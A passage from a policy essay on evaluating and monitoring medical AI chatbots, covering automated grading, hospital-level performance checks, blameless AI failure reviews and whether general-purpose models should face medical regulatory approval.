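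The retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared six models at once. Hospitals could hardly have done the same with six sepsis products. But the results for emergency cases depended heavily on the scoring rule, and a lab that automates a flawed rule will repeat its error thousands of times.

A grading model may also miss the same problems as the model it grades. Clinicians can look for these by checking a random sample of the answers the grader passed, as well as those it failed. A developer may train its models on published cases, deliberately or not, so outside testers need to keep some of their test cases secret.

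The same method can monitor real conversations after release, but the amount of review work rises quickly. Suppose there are 400 serious failures in 40 million daily conversations, and software catches 320 of them by flagging one conversation in 1,000. Clinicians would have to read 40,000 conversations a day. At five minutes each, this would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days, and over 99% of the conversations they read would be false alarms. If they instead read 1,000 conversations chosen at random, they would probably find no serious failures. Reading private conversations about health would also need its own justification.

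A lab could make this manageable by flagging far fewer conversations, though it would miss more failures. The clinicians would then mainly look for new kinds of mistakes that the lab could add to its tests, rather than try to protect every user.

### Checks by hospitals

A hospital can test a product on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend for sepsis models, and is in the best position to learn what happened to those patients.

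*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025) outlines how a hospital could automate part of the work. Every day or week, software would compare a tool's recent performance with its original performance and alert the staff responsible if the difference was too large. If a safety metric got much worse, the software would restore the previous version or keep the tool running without showing its results to clinicians.

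Joseph tried the wider framework on a tool that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital and another that looks for small lumps in lung scans. The hospital can eventually check whether each tool was right. A chatbot that summarises records, drafts letters and suggests drugs has no single measure of performance, so a hospital would have to choose a few uses to monitor and perhaps forbid the rest. The hospital can restore the chatbot's previous version only if the developer still offers it.

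Testing is hardest for small hospitals, which may have nobody to do it. Several hospitals could share the work, as they could with an "umbrella" privacy assessment, and each could then do a shorter check of its own. Without such help, a rule that makes hospitals responsible would mostly move the blame away from the developers. Hospitals also cannot check the chatbots that patients use at home.

### Learning from individual failures

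Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings, where they discuss patients who died or suffered complications and try to work out what to change. The discussion is meant to be blameless, so that people admit mistakes. Mui and colleagues propose similar meetings for AI.

Staff would first save the model's input and output, its version if known, and an account of what happened to the patient. A group of clinicians, safety staff and computing specialists would then identify what triggered the failure, how the tool or the people using it created the risk, and how it affected care. The group would then assign a named person to fix the problem by a deadline. In the methotrexate case, the hospital might add an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and ask a pharmacist to review risky refills.

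There is little evidence yet that this works. Mui and colleagues tried their classification on five invented cases. Two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's four authors, who would naturally understand the scheme the same way. Nobody measured whether the meetings would prevent later errors. The meetings would mainly take staff time, and hospitals could add AI cases to safety meetings they already hold.

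Such a meeting comes too late for the patient already harmed, but it can take place before another is harmed, especially if staff also report near misses. A blameless meeting might also protect a company that deserves blame, but Mui and colleagues intend the meetings to complement regulators' investigations, which can still establish fault.

These reviews leave out patients' independent use of consumer chatbots, which would be particularly difficult to review in this way. The hospital may not have the patient's conversation with the chatbot, and the lab doesn't know what happened to the patient afterwards. If patients agreed, the hospital and the lab could combine their records, for example when someone arrives at an emergency department after following a chatbot's advice. Emergency doctors could also ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot.

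### Should medicine have its own approval process?

A frontier lab might object to any medical approval of general-purpose models, because people also use them for law, finance, education and much else. If ten regulators had to approve every version and a lab released one every eight weeks, it would need about 65 approvals a year. Each release would have to wait for the slowest regulator, so a model that gave better advice about asthma might be delayed while a regulator checked its advice about pensions.

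Such a delay could harm patients. Newer models did much better than ChatGPT Health on the asthma case with test results, and people would have kept using the old model while regulators reviewed the new ones. This is a strong argument against requiring a medical regulator's approval before a general release.

The generality of these models is a weaker argument against regulating medical products built on them. A lab that advertises help with blood tests and connects to patients' records has chosen a medical use, whatever else its model can do. A regulator could review that product while letting the lab release the model for other purposes. Companies that make narrower health tools already have to go through review, and they could fairly complain if a competitor avoided it by making its product more general.

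But product approval would miss many health conversations, since early users had most of theirs outside ChatGPT Health. A strict approval process might also lead companies to drop the medical product and let people keep asking the ordinary chatbot, without whatever extra safeguards the health product had.

For ordinary conversations, regulators could instead require labs to publish each new model's test results on emergencies and let outsiders repeat the tests. This would be quick and would not require anyone to define the model's purpose. But it would fail one of the four conditions for an effective review, because publishing a bad result does not stop a release. The regulator would also need the power to act on the results. The National Commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to safety information and "tougher powers to protect patients", according to the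 Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. Whether those powers will apply to general-purpose chatbots depends largely on what the MHRA decides to count as a device.
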